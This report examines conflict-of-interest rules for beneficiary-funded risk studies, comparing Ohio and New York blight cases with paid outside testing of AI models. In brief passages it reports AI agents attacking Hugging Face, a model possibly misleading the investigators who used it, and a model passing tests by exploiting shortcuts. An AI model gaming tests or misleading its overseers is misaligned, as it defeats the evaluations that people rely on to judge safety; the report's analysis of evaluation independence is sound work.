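# Independence and conflict-of-interest rules for risk assessments paid for by those who benefit

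## Risk studies paid for by those who gain from the finding

Many decisions depend on a study that predicts harm. A city may clear a neighbourhood if consultants find it run down, and a company may release a product once testers find the risk low enough. Often the party that pays for the study is the one that gains from a particular finding. In this report, that party is the beneficiary, and whoever carries out the study is the assessor, whatever their job title (consultant, evaluator, auditor). A beneficiary-funded assessment is a study that the beneficiary pays for, directly or through a public agency.

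According to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Norwood v. Horney* (2006), the city of Norwood used a property developer's money to hire consultants, who found that the neighbourhood the developer wanted to rebuild was in danger of decay. OpenAI invites outside organisations to test its most capable models before release. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, and considers their results when making decisions about release.

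These two payers want opposite answers. The property developer gains from a finding of harm, because the city may then take the homes, while the AI company gains from a finding that its model poses little danger, because it can then sell the model. The main worry is therefore a false alarm in a property study and a missed danger in an AI study. The homeowners hurt by a false alarm are few, known by name, and have a strong reason to hire a lawyer, whereas most of the people whom an unsafe model might hurt will never learn that a test took place.

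A general instruction to err on the side of caution therefore does not solve the problem. Reporting a danger when in doubt protects the public from a bad AI model, but it also gives the property developer the finding that the developer paid for. An independence requirement, meaning a rule on who may select, pay, employ or instruct the assessor or edit the assessor's work, has to start from who gains, and that can be unclear. A test of whether an AI model can break into computers measures a danger but also a skill that some customers want, so the model's developer may welcome a high score for one reason and regret it for another.

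A study can be correct even if the party that benefits from its finding paid for it. A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway the assessor's judgment, whether or not it does. Actual bias means that the assessor reached a different finding than they would have reached from the same evidence without the tie. The appearance of a conflict is weaker than either. It means only that an outsider who knows just the public facts would reasonably suspect a tie, even if mistakenly.

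Proving bias requires a comparison, such as a second study of the same buildings or a large set of paid and unpaid studies, but proving a conflict of interest requires only the contract. In *Matter of Kaur v New York State Urban Dev. Corp* (Catterson, 2009), a New York appeals court found an "inseparable conflict" in one consultant's work for both Columbia University and the state agency during the dispute over the university's expansion in Manhattan. The court could find this without deciding whether the consultant's figures were right.

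A recent AI case shows that a conflict of interest can exist with no sign of bias. In July 2026, software agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use for the inquiry, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model from the same family as the attackers to read the agents' messages, more than 70,000 of them. The investigators admitted that they could not rule out that this model had misled them, so the concern is as much about the tool as about the funding. None of this is evidence that METR softened anything, but a sceptical reader has to take more on trust.

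### Where influence can enter

A beneficiary can bias a study at several points besides payment, which gets most of the attention, and a rule that covers one of these points may not cover the others.

Whoever commissions a study decides whether and when it happens and what question it addresses. "Is this area declining?" and "Would this area recover if the city left it alone?" are both fair questions about a neighbourhood, but they may well have different answers. In AI, the developer has usually held this power. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed outside checks on the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They observed that developers took part in outside testing voluntarily and could substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

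The choice of assessor may matter more than the fee, because it can bias the finding even when the assessor is completely honest. When competent firms sincerely disagree about what counts as decay, or about how dangerous a capability is, a beneficiary who chooses the firm can largely determine the finding without giving any improper instruction. Payment is the next concern, including the amount, the timing of instalments and any gifts in kind. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results and that some assessors decline payment.

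Unlike a consultant studying a neighbourhood, who can at least walk down the street, an assessor studying an unreleased model sees only what the developer opens up, for as long as the developer allows. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends to release. It grants deeper access, for example to versions that answer any request however harmful, where it considers this necessary. The longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's ratings of AI companies.

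Choices of method can change a result substantially even when every reported number is true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models could attack simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours. That estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

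The problem exists even if neither team is biased. An assessor who wanted a low danger score could stop the test at 10 million tokens and still publish an accurate report. OpenAI's guidance urges assessors to draw out the strongest performance they can, which runs against the company's apparent interest in a low score. But the company being tested is still advising on the test.

OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released go further. They require written approval before any publication, without limiting the grounds for refusal, and they treat as confidential the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review, so the clause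 has not worked as a blanket ban.

A beneficiary who controls publication can mislead readers without altering the text of any study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest study of a borderline case has a 30% chance of favouring the beneficiary through ordinary measurement error. If the beneficiary commissions three independent studies and may withhold the unfavourable ones, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable study to publish.

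### Eminent domain, blight and the courts

In the property cases, a court may review the decision based on the study. How closely the court reviews it depends on some American law that is assumed in the later cases.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use, with compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution sets both conditions. Compensation is normally the market value, which excludes what a home means to the people living in it, so an owner who does not want to sell at any price has to dispute the public use. The study bears on that dispute through blight, the legal finding that an area is so run down that the government may clear or redevelop it. Removing blight counts as a public use even if the land then goes to a private developer.

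The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berman v. Parker*, from 1954. The owner of a department store in a poor part of Washington, D.C., objected that his store was not blighted and that other businesses would end up with the land. The Court unanimously sided with the government, holding that planners could treat the area as a whole and that judges should not reappraise the planners' decision. The statute it upheld did not define "slums" or "blighted areas".

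Half a century later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, wanted offices, housing and a hotel on 90 acres next to a planned research site of the drug company Pfizer. Nobody alleged that the fifteen properties at issue were in poor condition. The justices accepted, five to four, that economic development was a public purpose. The majority also refused to require a "reasonable certainty" that the promised benefits would arrive, though it left states free to set stricter rules.

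Both decisions rest on judicial deference. A deferring court asks whether officials had a rational basis for their conclusion, not whether it would have reached the same one. In New York, once the agency shows an adequate basis, the owners have to prove that its determination was "corrupt or without foundation", in Catterson's words. If officials adopt a study paid for by a beneficiary and the court defers to them, the study may never be checked by anyone without a stake in the project.

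Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote was needed for the majority in *Kelo*, saw a similar danger. He wrote separately that courts should strike down a taking if it is clearly shown that officials meant to favour a particular private party, with only incidental or pretextual benefits to the public. He said a judge who hears a plausible accusation of favouritism should take it seriously and examine the record, while still presuming that the government acted reasonably. He also left room for a presumption against the government in some class of cases where the risk of "undetected impermissible favoritism" was acute.

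Kennedy was reassured about New London largely by the order of events. The state had committed substantial public money before most of the private beneficiaries were known, and the city had reviewed several plans and picked its developer from a group of applicants. Kennedy did not discuss who pays for studies, but much of that reassurance is gone when a developer has already chosen the site and is funding the study that will justify the taking.

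### When a false report pays

A small model helps to sort out what the various independence rules do. Suppose that the honest finding would disappoint the beneficiary, and that the assessor is considering a false one that would please. Let p1 be the chance that the beneficiary hires the assessor again after a favourable report, p0 the chance after an unfavourable one, and V the value of that future work. Let d be the chance that someone detects the falsehood, and L the assessor's loss if caught, in lawsuits, licences and reputation. The false report pays when

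(p1 − p0) × V > d × L

The fee for the present study does not appear, because the assessor collects it either way.

In an invented example, an assessor has an 80% chance of more work after a favourable report and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one, and that work is worth $400,000. The expected gain from a falsely favourable report is then 0.5 × $400,000, or $200,000. If the chance of detection is 5% and the assessor would lose $2 million if caught, the expected loss is only $100,000, so lying is profitable. Each kind of rule changes a different term in this calculation, and with these numbers any one of the rules below would make lying unprofitable.

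| Rule | Term it changes | Invented change | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | none | none | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A public body selects the assessor | p1 − p0 | 0.5 to 0.05 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| A limit on later work for the same payer | V | $400,000 to $150,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| A back-check, in which someone else re-measures a sample of the results | d | 5% to 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
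| Heavier liability, or loss of a licence | L | $2 million to $5 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The table omits a popular safeguard, the promise that payment will not depend on the result. Without it, the assessor might earn, say, a further $60,000 for a favourable finding, making the gain from lying $260,000. The promise reduces that gain to $200,000, which is still twice the expected loss in this example. OpenAI's assurance on this point is useful, but it does not change the assessor's prospect of being hired again.

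V does not have to be money either. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor's access to future models depends on staying on good terms with the developer, which may create pressure to avoid damaging findings even if the assessor takes no fee. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, so they are well placed to know, although their employers might also gain from the expanded auditing the paper recommends.

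The model treats the beneficiary as the only source of future work, but an assessor with other clients, such as insurers or regulators who value strictness, could lose more business by pleasing the beneficiary than it gains. The model also assumes that an assessor who misreports does so knowingly, after weighing d against L. An assessor who has come to share the beneficiary's view and believes the report makes no such calculation, so heavier penalties will probably do little to change the finding. Changing who selects the assessor or adding a back-check might change it.

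The term d is the hardest to determine because it depends on whether a false finding can be shown to be false. If an AI company relies on a mistaken safety report to release a model, users may expose the mistake, though perhaps only by getting hurt. A mistaken forecast of urban decay is safer for its author, because once the developer has demolished the houses, nobody can observe what would have become of the street. If the legal test is only whether the area was "in danger of" declining, it is hard to say what observation would have refuted the forecast even if the houses had been left standing.

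## Defining the harm before commissioning the study: Norwood, Ohio

The words "in danger of" come from the municipal code of Norwood, a small Ohio city surrounded by Cincinnati. By 2002 Norwood had lost its General Motors plant and much of its other industry, and its government was running a deficit. In the neighbourhood along Edwards Road, the construction of Interstate 71 more than thirty years earlier had turned some streets into dead ends, shortened front yards and brought in traffic.

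### The developer's plan and the holdouts

The developer Jeffrey Anderson's business owned two shopping centres and an office tower next to the neighbourhood. In 2002 his partnership, Rookwood Partners, proposed to replace the houses with more than 200 flats and over 500,000 square feet of offices and shops. Norwood expected nearly $2 million a year in revenue from the project. The city's whole annual budget was $18 million, according to *The Condemned*, a magazine report on the dispute (Greenberg, 2005).

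Anderson asked the city council for an urban-renewal study in January 2002, before he contacted any of the homeowners. Norwood's code did not allow the city to take property for renewal without one. The council told him to buy what he could first. He offered owners 35% above market value, but only if all their neighbours signed too, and said he would ask the city to condemn (take by eminent domain) the property of anyone who refused. He also dropped 28 houses from the plan, in the section where opposition was strongest. By the end of the year, 5 of the remaining 69 owners were still refusing. One of them, Joe Horney, told Greenberg that he decided to refuse because of the threat of condemnation.

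The council authorised the study in April 2003 and used Rookwood's money to hire the consulting firm Kinzelman Kline Gossman (KKG). In August it unanimously adopted the resulting plan by emergency ordinance. On the same day it authorised a contract that made Rookwood liable for all the city's costs in taking the holdouts' property. Those costs included the city's legal fees, according to *Ohio Judge Upholds Use of Eminent Domain In Nice Neighborhood* (Kramer, 2004), a press release from the owners' law firm. In November the city went to court to take the properties.

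Rick Dettmer, who ran Norwood's development office, told Greenberg that the city was not paying and that, if it had been, he might have preferred to redevelop its decaying downtown, less than a mile away. The developer's money therefore largely determined which part of Norwood KKG would examine. The council could not have learned from even an honest study of Edwards Road whether another part of the city needed help more.

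### The code's test and KKG's reasoning

The code gave the city two grounds for taking property. An area could already be a "slum, blighted or deteriorated area", which required, among other things, that a majority of its buildings be in seriously bad condition. Or it could be a deteriorating area. To count as that, an area had to meet four requirements:

- It was not already a slum, blighted or deteriorated.
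- It had at least one of eleven conditions: incompatible land uses, uses that did not conform to zoning, too little parking, faulty street arrangement, obsolete division into lots, inadequate utilities, "diversity of ownership", unpaid taxes, population growth without new housing and facilities, high turnover of occupants, or poor maintenance.
- Because of those conditions, it was detrimental to public health, safety, morals and general welfare.
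- It would deteriorate, or was in danger of deteriorating, into a blighted area.

Any one of the eleven conditions could be enough, and the code set no minimum degree for any of them. It also did not specify how likely the decline had to be or how soon it had to occur.

KKG accepted that many of the homes were in fair to good condition. But the highway and the businesses that followed it had already damaged the area as a place to live, and KKG thought detached houses were no longer the best use of the land. Developers wanted the sites, there was consumer demand, and most owners were willing to sell. KKG's case depended on its prediction that businesses would therefore keep replacing houses one plot at a time, and that this "piecemeal" conversion would harm the area's appearance and how it functioned.

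The council relied on seven conditions: congestion around the existing Rookwood projects, traffic noise, the division of the land among many small owners, dead-end streets without enough room to turn around, driveways from which residents had to back onto busy roads, front yards that road-widening had cut to a few feet in places, and light at night from neighbouring developments.

Some of these problems were real. Nobody disputed the dead ends, which are dangerous if an ambulance cannot turn round. But several of the supposed signs of decline came from Anderson, the beneficiary. The congestion was around his own projects, and some of the light probably came from them too. Most owners were willing to sell after he had offered them well above the market price, and if that counts as evidence that a neighbourhood is failing, any developer with enough money can create the evidence.

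KKG's conclusion also did not meet the code's test. A street where busy shops gradually replace houses is not becoming a slum, even if its residents dislike the change.

The owners thought the study was a fraud. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented them, argued that KKG had worked towards a predetermined result. It also pointed out that the city was responsible for defects such as broken pavements and badly designed streets. A city that could use such defects as evidence of blight would benefit from neglecting its own repairs. Horney said the White House would also qualify as blighted, since it is over 40 years old, lacks parking and stands among commercial buildings.

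The city's argument was mostly about need. Mayor Tom Williams said that the council had acted reluctantly, partly to secure tax revenue. Tim Burke, the city's lawyer, maintained that the project would benefit public welfare (National Center for Public Policy Research, *Ohio Supreme Court Smacks Down Effort to Eject Families from Homes*, 2007). Most of the neighbours agreed with the city. Some showed Greenberg cracked foundations and an overgrown yard with rats, and were furious with the holdouts. Their evidence deserves some weight because they lived there, but they too stood to gain from a finding of decline, since Anderson would not pay them until he had secured the remaining properties.

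### Why the study survived two courts

The owners challenged the study at a five-day hearing. Judge Beth Myers ruled in June 2004 that it had numerous flaws. KKG had counted several negative factors twice and included others it should have left out. It had also mixed up the criteria for a blighted area with those for a deteriorating area, although the code made the two mutually exclusive.

Bullock and Berliner give examples in *Berman and Beyond*, though as the owners' lawyers they had a strong incentive to pick the worst. They found that KKG had listed zoning problems under at least five headings, street layout under three, and missing handrails, in the same words, under two. KKG had also listed weeds and cars parked in front of houses. The repetition matters because a council member who counts the headings will think the area is in much worse condition than one who counts the defects.

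The KKG principal responsible for the plan further undermined the study by testifying that the neighbourhood was neither blighted nor becoming blighted. He could not conclude that it was conducive to disease or crime, or detrimental to public health, safety or welfare. He thought it was at most deteriorating as a neighbourhood of single-family houses. That did not meet the code's definition, which required both a present detriment and a danger of blight. However, a second KKG witness and the city's planning director testified that the area was in danger of becoming blighted.

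A firm that had simply sold its opinion is unlikely to have let its principal contradict the conclusion in court. KKG may have answered honestly both times, but less precisely in the study because the question there was less precise than the one at trial.

Myers nevertheless allowed the takings. She held that the city had abused its discretion in calling the area blighted, because there was so little evidence that a majority of the buildings met that test. But she deferred to the council on whether the area was deteriorating, asking only whether it had followed a sound reasoning process. She found that the dead ends, the traffic and the other undisputed conditions were enough to meet that standard. She thought the study had some reliability despite its errors.

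In May 2005 the First District Court of Appeals upheld her decision. Ohio law put the burden of proof on the owners, and the judges gave the council's finding great weight. They held that the question concerned the area as a whole, not any individual house, and that existing conditions were not the only consideration.

This approach made the errors in the study almost irrelevant. The judges were reviewing the council's decision, not KKG's report, and the council could cite seven conditions that anyone could go and see. Nobody had to show that such conditions usually lead to blight. The council could rely on its consultants for that, and the courts deferred to the council.

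The owners also argued that the renewal plan was a pretext for building the Rookwood project. The appeals court disagreed, citing the mayor's testimony that the city could not afford to fix the area's problems without Rookwood. It described KKG as independent and saw no evidence in the record that Rookwood had controlled the firm or the outcome of its survey. The record showed only that Rookwood had given KKG information about its plans. That does not prove that the money had no effect, but the owners had a full trial in which to find evidence of control, and the Supreme Court of Ohio did not contradict the appeals court on this point.

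### Why the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected the standard

On 26 July 2006 the Supreme Court of Ohio unanimously reversed the lower courts. Somin (2006) thought the ruling might be the most important eminent domain decision since *Kelo*.

The justices accepted that courts owe some deference to a city's finding that an area is already blighted, but they had never approved "deteriorating area" as a ground for taking property. They thought independent review was even more important here because the land was going to a private company. They therefore applied heightened scrutiny, a stricter form of review for laws that affect fundamental rights.

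One of the court's objections was that the definition was too vague, a "standardless standard". A law has to give ordinary people fair notice of what it covers and be specific enough to prevent officials from applying it arbitrarily. The conditions that supported the finding in Norwood exist in almost every American city neighbourhood, and the court gave two very expensive ones as examples, Beacon Hill in Boston and Nob Hill in San Francisco. "Diversity of ownership" might mean that one property had several owners, or only that different people owned different properties. The trial judge had chosen the second meaning, which covers nearly every street of private houses. Divided ownership supposedly harms an area by obstructing redevelopment, yet Rookwood had won over almost every owner without apparent difficulty.

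The other objection was that the standard was speculative. It allowed the city to act on what the neighbourhood might become, which the court remarked might be no more likely to happen than not. A city has to show that the property's existing condition makes it a threat. A more exact forecast, such as a third of the houses being empty within ten years, would resolve the vagueness but still could not justify a taking in Ohio.

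The only justification left was the money that the new development would bring. Unlike the majority in *Kelo*, the Ohio court held that economic benefit alone is not a public use, so it rejected the takings.

The court mentioned Rookwood's funding of the KKG study in its account of the facts but drew no legal conclusion from it. The takings would have failed in the same way if Norwood had paid for the study out of taxes. The justices came closest to the subject when they warned that financial gain, to the government or to a private party, may influence a government's decision to take property for private development. They responded by requiring closer review by judges, and made no rule about consultants.

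They also struck down a state law that barred courts from stopping demolition during an appeal. Rookwood had already begun knocking down houses in the neighbourhood, and the holdouts' homes were probably still standing only because the court had ordered a halt while it considered the case. A court's power to halt demolition is a useful protection for anyone who wants a second assessor to check a study.

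### Ohio's new definition of blight

Ohio's legislature then wrote a stricter definition of blight, which took effect on 10 October 2007 (Ohio Revised Code, *Blighted area defined*, 2007). According to an article by a state representative, excerpted by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a state task force had recommended that a city take homes to clear blight only if at least half the properties in the neighbourhood were contaminated, unsafe or badly deteriorated. The legislature set the share at 70% of parcels.

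| | Norwood's "deteriorating area" | Ohio's "blighted area" since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor judges | the area as a whole | each parcel, then the area |
| Share of parcels that must qualify | none stated | at least 70% |
| Relevant time | a danger of future blight is enough | present condition and use |
| Ownership | "diversity of ownership" counts | counts only if the owner, or most of a parcel's owners, cannot be found |
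| A better use or higher tax revenue | not excluded | excluded |

Under the Ohio Revised Code, any one of three serious defects can make a parcel blighted: a building so dilapidated, unsanitary, unsafe or infested that the responsible agency has designated it unfit for use; a direct threat to public health or safety from contamination or similar hazards; or unpaid taxes that exceed the value of the land. Otherwise, the parcel must have at least two of sixteen lesser conditions that together either harm nearby property values or involve land-use problems that zoning and similar rules cannot reasonably correct.

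Seventy parcels in a neighbourhood of 99 would have to qualify. According to the Institute for Justice, KKG found no dilapidated buildings and no unpaid taxes among the 99 homes and businesses on Edwards Road. The serious defects would therefore probably have contributed little or nothing to the 70.

The lesser conditions give an assessor more discretion. They still include age and obsolescence, faulty lot layout and location in an area with inadequate streets, all of which a whole neighbourhood may share. An assessor who wanted to find blight on Edwards Road today would start with these conditions. The main obstacle would be showing their combined effect on property values or land use, and that finding still depends a good deal on a consultant's judgment.

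Another section of the Ohio Revised Code, *Taking necessary for public use*, now requires the agency to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that a taking is necessary and for a public use. The agency may no longer find blight by emergency ordinance, as Norwood had done. Before taking property in a blighted area, it must adopt a development plan that includes at least one study of the public need, and all the costs of developing the plan must be "publicly financed". The legislature thus addressed payment, which the court had not done. The section does not specify whether a developer may reimburse the public later.

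A finding of blight is still valuable to a developer. Ohio generally forbids taking property for private commercial projects unless the agency proves blight, according to the County Commissioners Association of Ohio.

### Writing a test that a study can fail

A required percentage does not help if every building has the condition being counted. Cincinnati's blight ordinance already required at least half the buildings in an area to meet several criteria, and either at least a quarter to be "deteriorated or deteriorating" or the public improvements to be in general decay. The city's architect, Jeffrey Stine, assumed that a building begins to deteriorate as soon as it is finished, and concluded that 100% of the buildings in his study area showed deterioration. Hildebrandt (2007), in *Cincinnati v. Clif Cor Co*, applied the Norwood ruling and held that this was no standard. Stine worked for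 the city, not a developer, so assigning the study to a public employee had not solved the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that 20% of the neighbourhoods a city might study are heading for blight. If 90% of those meet a loose definition, but so do 85% of the sound ones, a positive finding raises the probability of blight only from 20% to about 21%. If a better definition still includes 90% of the neighbourhoods heading for blight but only 10% of the sound ones, a positive finding raises the probability to about 69%. Every neighbourhood met Stine's definition, so his finding of deterioration could not change the probability.

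A commissioner can check for this fault before hiring anyone by applying the draft definition to places that everyone agrees are sound. In Lakewood, another Ohio city, a blight study counted the lack of a two-car attached garage or a second full bathroom against a house. Bullock and Berliner report that the homes of the mayor and every council member would have been blighted by the same standards, which someone could have discovered in an afternoon by checking the property records.

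Norwood had a written definition of the harm before it hired KKG, so writing one early is not enough. The city should also have decided what result would make it leave the houses alone, and put that in KKG's instructions. For Edwards Road, the instructions could have told KKG to count each defect once, compare the area with similar neighbourhoods elsewhere in Norwood, and disregard both congestion from the developer's own projects and owners' willingness to sell at a premium. KKG might still have found a problem with the dead ends, but it would have had to explain why the city should demolish the neighbourhood rather than build somewhere for vehicles to turn.

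Under Ohio's strict definition, a city that sees an area declining may have to wait until 70% of the parcels are blighted before it can take the whole area, and by then the residents will have lived through the decline. Ohio has in effect chosen to miss some real cases of blight to avoid finding blight where there is none, which seems reasonable when the remedy is to take people's homes.

Requiring proof of present harm would be a poor choice for an AI model, because someone would have to be hurt first. The commissioner needs a forecast, so the definition has to state in advance which harm, at what probability and over what period, would stop the release.

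## Choosing an assessor free of ties to the beneficiary: Columbia University's expansion in Manhattanville

When Columbia University planned a new campus in upper Manhattan, the firm that studied the neighbourhood for the state was already working for Columbia on the same project. The owners in Norwood, by contrast, never showed that the consultants had any tie to the developer beyond the money for the study.

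Columbia wanted about 17 acres of Manhattanville, a mostly commercial part of West Harlem, for 16 new buildings and a shared basement seven storeys deep. It estimated the cost at $6.28 billion and would pay all of it. Some owners refused to sell, including the storage company Tuck-It-Away and the owners of two petrol stations. To get their land, Columbia needed the Empire State Development Corporation (ESDC), a state agency with the power of eminent domain. ESDC could use that power if it found the area "substandard or insanitary". New York's statute defines the phrase to include blighted areas and, like Norwood's code, merely "deteriorating" ones.

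### Three studies in five years

Columbia approached New York City's development agency in 2001. The agency's master plan for West Harlem, published in August 2002, proposed rezoning and did not describe any blight, according to Catterson, the judge who later wrote the main opinion against the project. Columbia started buying property there the same year. In 2003 the city agency hired Urbitran, an engineering and planning firm, to survey the neighbourhood, and in August 2004 it published Urbitran's conclusion that the area was blighted.

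In June 2004 Columbia hired Allee King Rosen & Fleming (AKRF), an environmental planning firm, to help plan the campus, write the environmental impact statement and seek approvals from public agencies. On 30 July 2004 Columbia agreed to pay ESDC's costs on the project. According to Catterson (2008), in *Matter of Tuck-It-Away Assoc., L.P. v Empire State Dev. Corp*, the agreement said Columbia would pay for AKRF to carry out a blight study. If that is accurate, Columbia and ESDC had settled on AKRF as the assessor two years before ESDC hired it.

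ESDC's staff had doubts about Urbitran's study by December 2004 and thought the agency would need its own findings. They did little until March 2006, when they began talking to AKRF. ESDC hired the firm that September, partly because AKRF already knew the site. The agency had also used AKRF in earlier condemnations. AKRF brought in structural engineers, inspected every lot and reported on 1 November 2007 that the area was blighted. Columbia paid AKRF's fees for the study, according to CityLand's *ESDC loses FOIL case on Columbia project's files*.

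Meanwhile the owners had sued to see ESDC's files. In the summer of 2007 a trial judge, Shirley Werner Kornreich, ruled that AKRF was not neutral enough for ESDC to keep its communications with the firm secret. ESDC appealed. In February 2008, while the appeal was pending, ESDC's outside lawyers hired a second firm, Earth Tech, which had never worked for Columbia. Earth Tech reported in May that its findings substantially confirmed AKRF's. The appeals court ruled against ESDC on 15 July, and two days later ESDC adopted the plan for the campus. It approved taking the land in December.

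| Study | Who hired the assessor | Assessor's ties to Columbia | What Columbia held around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbitran, August 2004 | the city's development agency, in 2003 | none that the courts mentioned | 51% of the property (October 2003) |
| AKRF, November 2007 | ESDC, in 2006, at Columbia's expense | Columbia's consultant since June 2004 | 48 of 67 lots, owned or under contract |
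| Earth Tech, May 2008 | ESDC's lawyers, in February 2008 | none before; no work for Columbia allowed during the contract | 48 of 67 lots, owned or under contract |

### What the shared consultant cost the agency

New York's Freedom of Information Law presumes that government records are open. It exempts internal discussions so that officials can speak frankly to one another. The state's courts had extended this exemption to advice from outside consultants, reasoning that a consultant hired by an agency does the job of an employee.

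The court had to decide whether that theory still holds when the consultant has another client who wants a particular answer. Catterson took his test from a 2001 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a dispute over river water, in which the justices observed that the consultants covered by the exemption typically represented no interest except the agency's. AKRF did not fit that description. It had surveyed and mapped the site for Columbia, worked on the design of the basement and represented Columbia before other public bodies. It had also attended planning meetings with ESDC alongside Columbia's officials and lawyers. Columbia needed ESDC to adopt its plan, and its interest in a finding of blight was almost inseparable from that need. By three votes to one, the court ordered ESDC to release the AKRF documents.

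ESDC had argued that AKRF kept separate teams for its two clients and had promised confidentiality. Neither Kornreich nor the appeals court accepted this as a solution, and they were right not to. Separating the teams can stop them from sharing information, but both still work for a firm that stands to lose a large client if the project fails.

Justice Buckley, who dissented on this point, complained that the majority had acted on the mere appearance of bias, without asking whether AKRF was the best-qualified firm or had given good advice. He also pointed out that employees can have strong opinions about the result, and that agencies might now avoid useful advisers. The ruling left ESDC free to hire anyone it liked and took away only its right to keep the correspondence private. In the earlier model of the false report, losing that privacy raises the chance of detection without requiring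 anyone to prove bias first. Buckley's objection would be serious if the court had forbidden ESDC to hire AKRF, because few firms know both a site and the law of blight.

The remedy was slow, though. After the ruling, ESDC released its correspondence with AKRF but appealed the order to disclose other documents, including some about its payment agreement with Columbia, which automatically suspended that order. ESDC refused to keep the project's public record open until the dispute was over, and closed it on 30 October 2008. In late 2009, about a year after ESDC decided to take the land, the state's highest court ordered ESDC to release the last five documents.

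### Conflict of interest or proof of bias

In December 2009 the same appeals court, the Appellate Division, annulled the takings by three votes to two. Only two of the five judges, Catterson and Nardelli, held that ESDC had failed to show blight. Justice Richter cast the third vote on the narrower ground that ESDC had denied the owners a fair hearing by closing the record while withholding documents.

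The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed that decision on 24 June 2010. All seven judges voted to let the takings go ahead, and six of them joined the opinion by Judge Ciparick. She began with the standard of review. Nine days before the Appellate Division ruled, the court had held in another case that judges may override a finding of blight only where there is no room for reasonable disagreement. In her view, Catterson should not have weighed the evidence afresh.

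Catterson saw AKRF's double role as part of a pattern. Columbia's lawyers, consultants and architects had drafted every document in the plan, and Columbia had paid for all the studies. The only alternative considered was the local community board's plan, which ESDC rejected because it did not meet Columbia's needs as Columbia had defined them. Catterson found that Manhattanville had almost none of the features of New London's planning that had reassured Justice Kennedy in *Kelo*, such as public money and a choice among several developers.

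Ciparick asked whether any of this had changed the study. She held that nothing in the record showed AKRF's work to be compromised "simply because" it had separately prepared an environmental impact statement for Columbia. That understates AKRF's role. She noted in her own summary of the facts that Columbia had also hired the firm to help it win approval from public agencies, and a firm paid to win an approval has more at stake than one paid to estimate traffic and noise.

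The rulings of 2008 and 2010 are nonetheless compatible, because the burden of proof fell on different parties. In the freedom-of-information case, ESDC had to justify its secrecy, so any doubt about AKRF's neutrality counted against the agency. In the case about the land, the owners had to prove bad faith, and the facts that had established a conflict of interest were not enough to prove actual bias.

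The owners also lost their argument about the withheld documents. They had received about 8,000 pages, including both of ESDC's blight studies, and Ciparick found that they had not explained why the withheld documents mattered. That is hard to explain without seeing the documents, although by 2010 the owners had won the right to them.

### Whether a second study cures the first

The judges also disagreed about Earth Tech. Justice Tom, writing for the two dissenters in 2009, thought that hiring a firm with no ties to Columbia had eliminated any conflict. Ciparick largely agreed. She rejected the claim that Earth Tech had rubber-stamped AKRF's report, because the firm's engineers had inspected each lot, taken their own photographs and gathered their own data.

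Catterson focused on Earth Tech's instructions. Under its contract, Earth Tech had to "audit, examine and evaluate" AKRF's study, and ESDC had asked it to "replicate" that study with the same method. He called the hiring a transparent attempt to protect ESDC from the damage that AKRF had done. Richter was more measured but agreed that repeating the method was dangerous, because if AKRF had chosen one that suited Columbia, Earth Tech's study would have had the same bias.

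Both descriptions of Earth Tech's work appear to be accurate, since a firm can collect entirely new data by an old method. Such a study can find certain kinds of error. If AKRF had invented cracked walls or exaggerated the number of bad buildings, for example, engineers visiting the same lots would probably have noticed. Earth Tech found slightly more lots in poor condition than AKRF had, so AKRF is unlikely to have made up its observations.

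A repeat study is much less useful when the fault lies in what the first assessor set out to measure. According to Catterson, ESDC had authorised AKRF to "highlight" the blight conditions it found and to write reports on individual buildings that focused on signs of blight. An engineer with those instructions will record a broken awning and leave out a new roof. ESDC had also asked for trends in property values and rental demand, and its lawyers wanted to know what condition the buildings had been in when Columbia acquired them. AKRF's final report covered none of this, and Earth Tech didn't examine property values or rental demand either.

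The owners submitted their own study, which argued that the area was not blighted. It did examine property values, rental demand and proposals for new businesses. The owners had as strong an interest in the answer as Columbia did, so their study deserves no more trust than AKRF's. But the two sides mostly disagreed about which facts count as evidence of blight, and having a second team inspect the same buildings could not settle that.

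A second study can reduce error much more if the second firm chooses its own method, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a neighbourhood is sound, but there is a 30% chance that the chosen method would lead any competent firm to call it blighted. When the method does not have that effect, each firm still has a separate 10% chance of reaching the wrong finding through its own mistakes or bias. One study will then be wrong 37% of the time. Two firms using the same method will both be wrong about 31% of the time, a small improvement for the price of a second study. If the second firm chooses its own method, with the same failure rates but unrelated faults, both will be wrong only about 14% of the time.

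The way Earth Tech was hired also limited its independence. ESDC, which needed the finding, chose the firm while the first study was being challenged in court. The law firm that hired Earth Tech for ESDC, Carter Ledyard & Milburn, was also defending ESDC in the freedom-of-information case. Columbia had agreed to cover ESDC's costs, so it probably paid for this study as well. The contract barred Earth Tech from working for Columbia only during its term, and an engineering firm might well hope for work on a $6.28 billion building project once its report was finished. There is no evidence that Earth Tech hoped for such work or was offered any, but a longer ban would have been little burden to ESDC.

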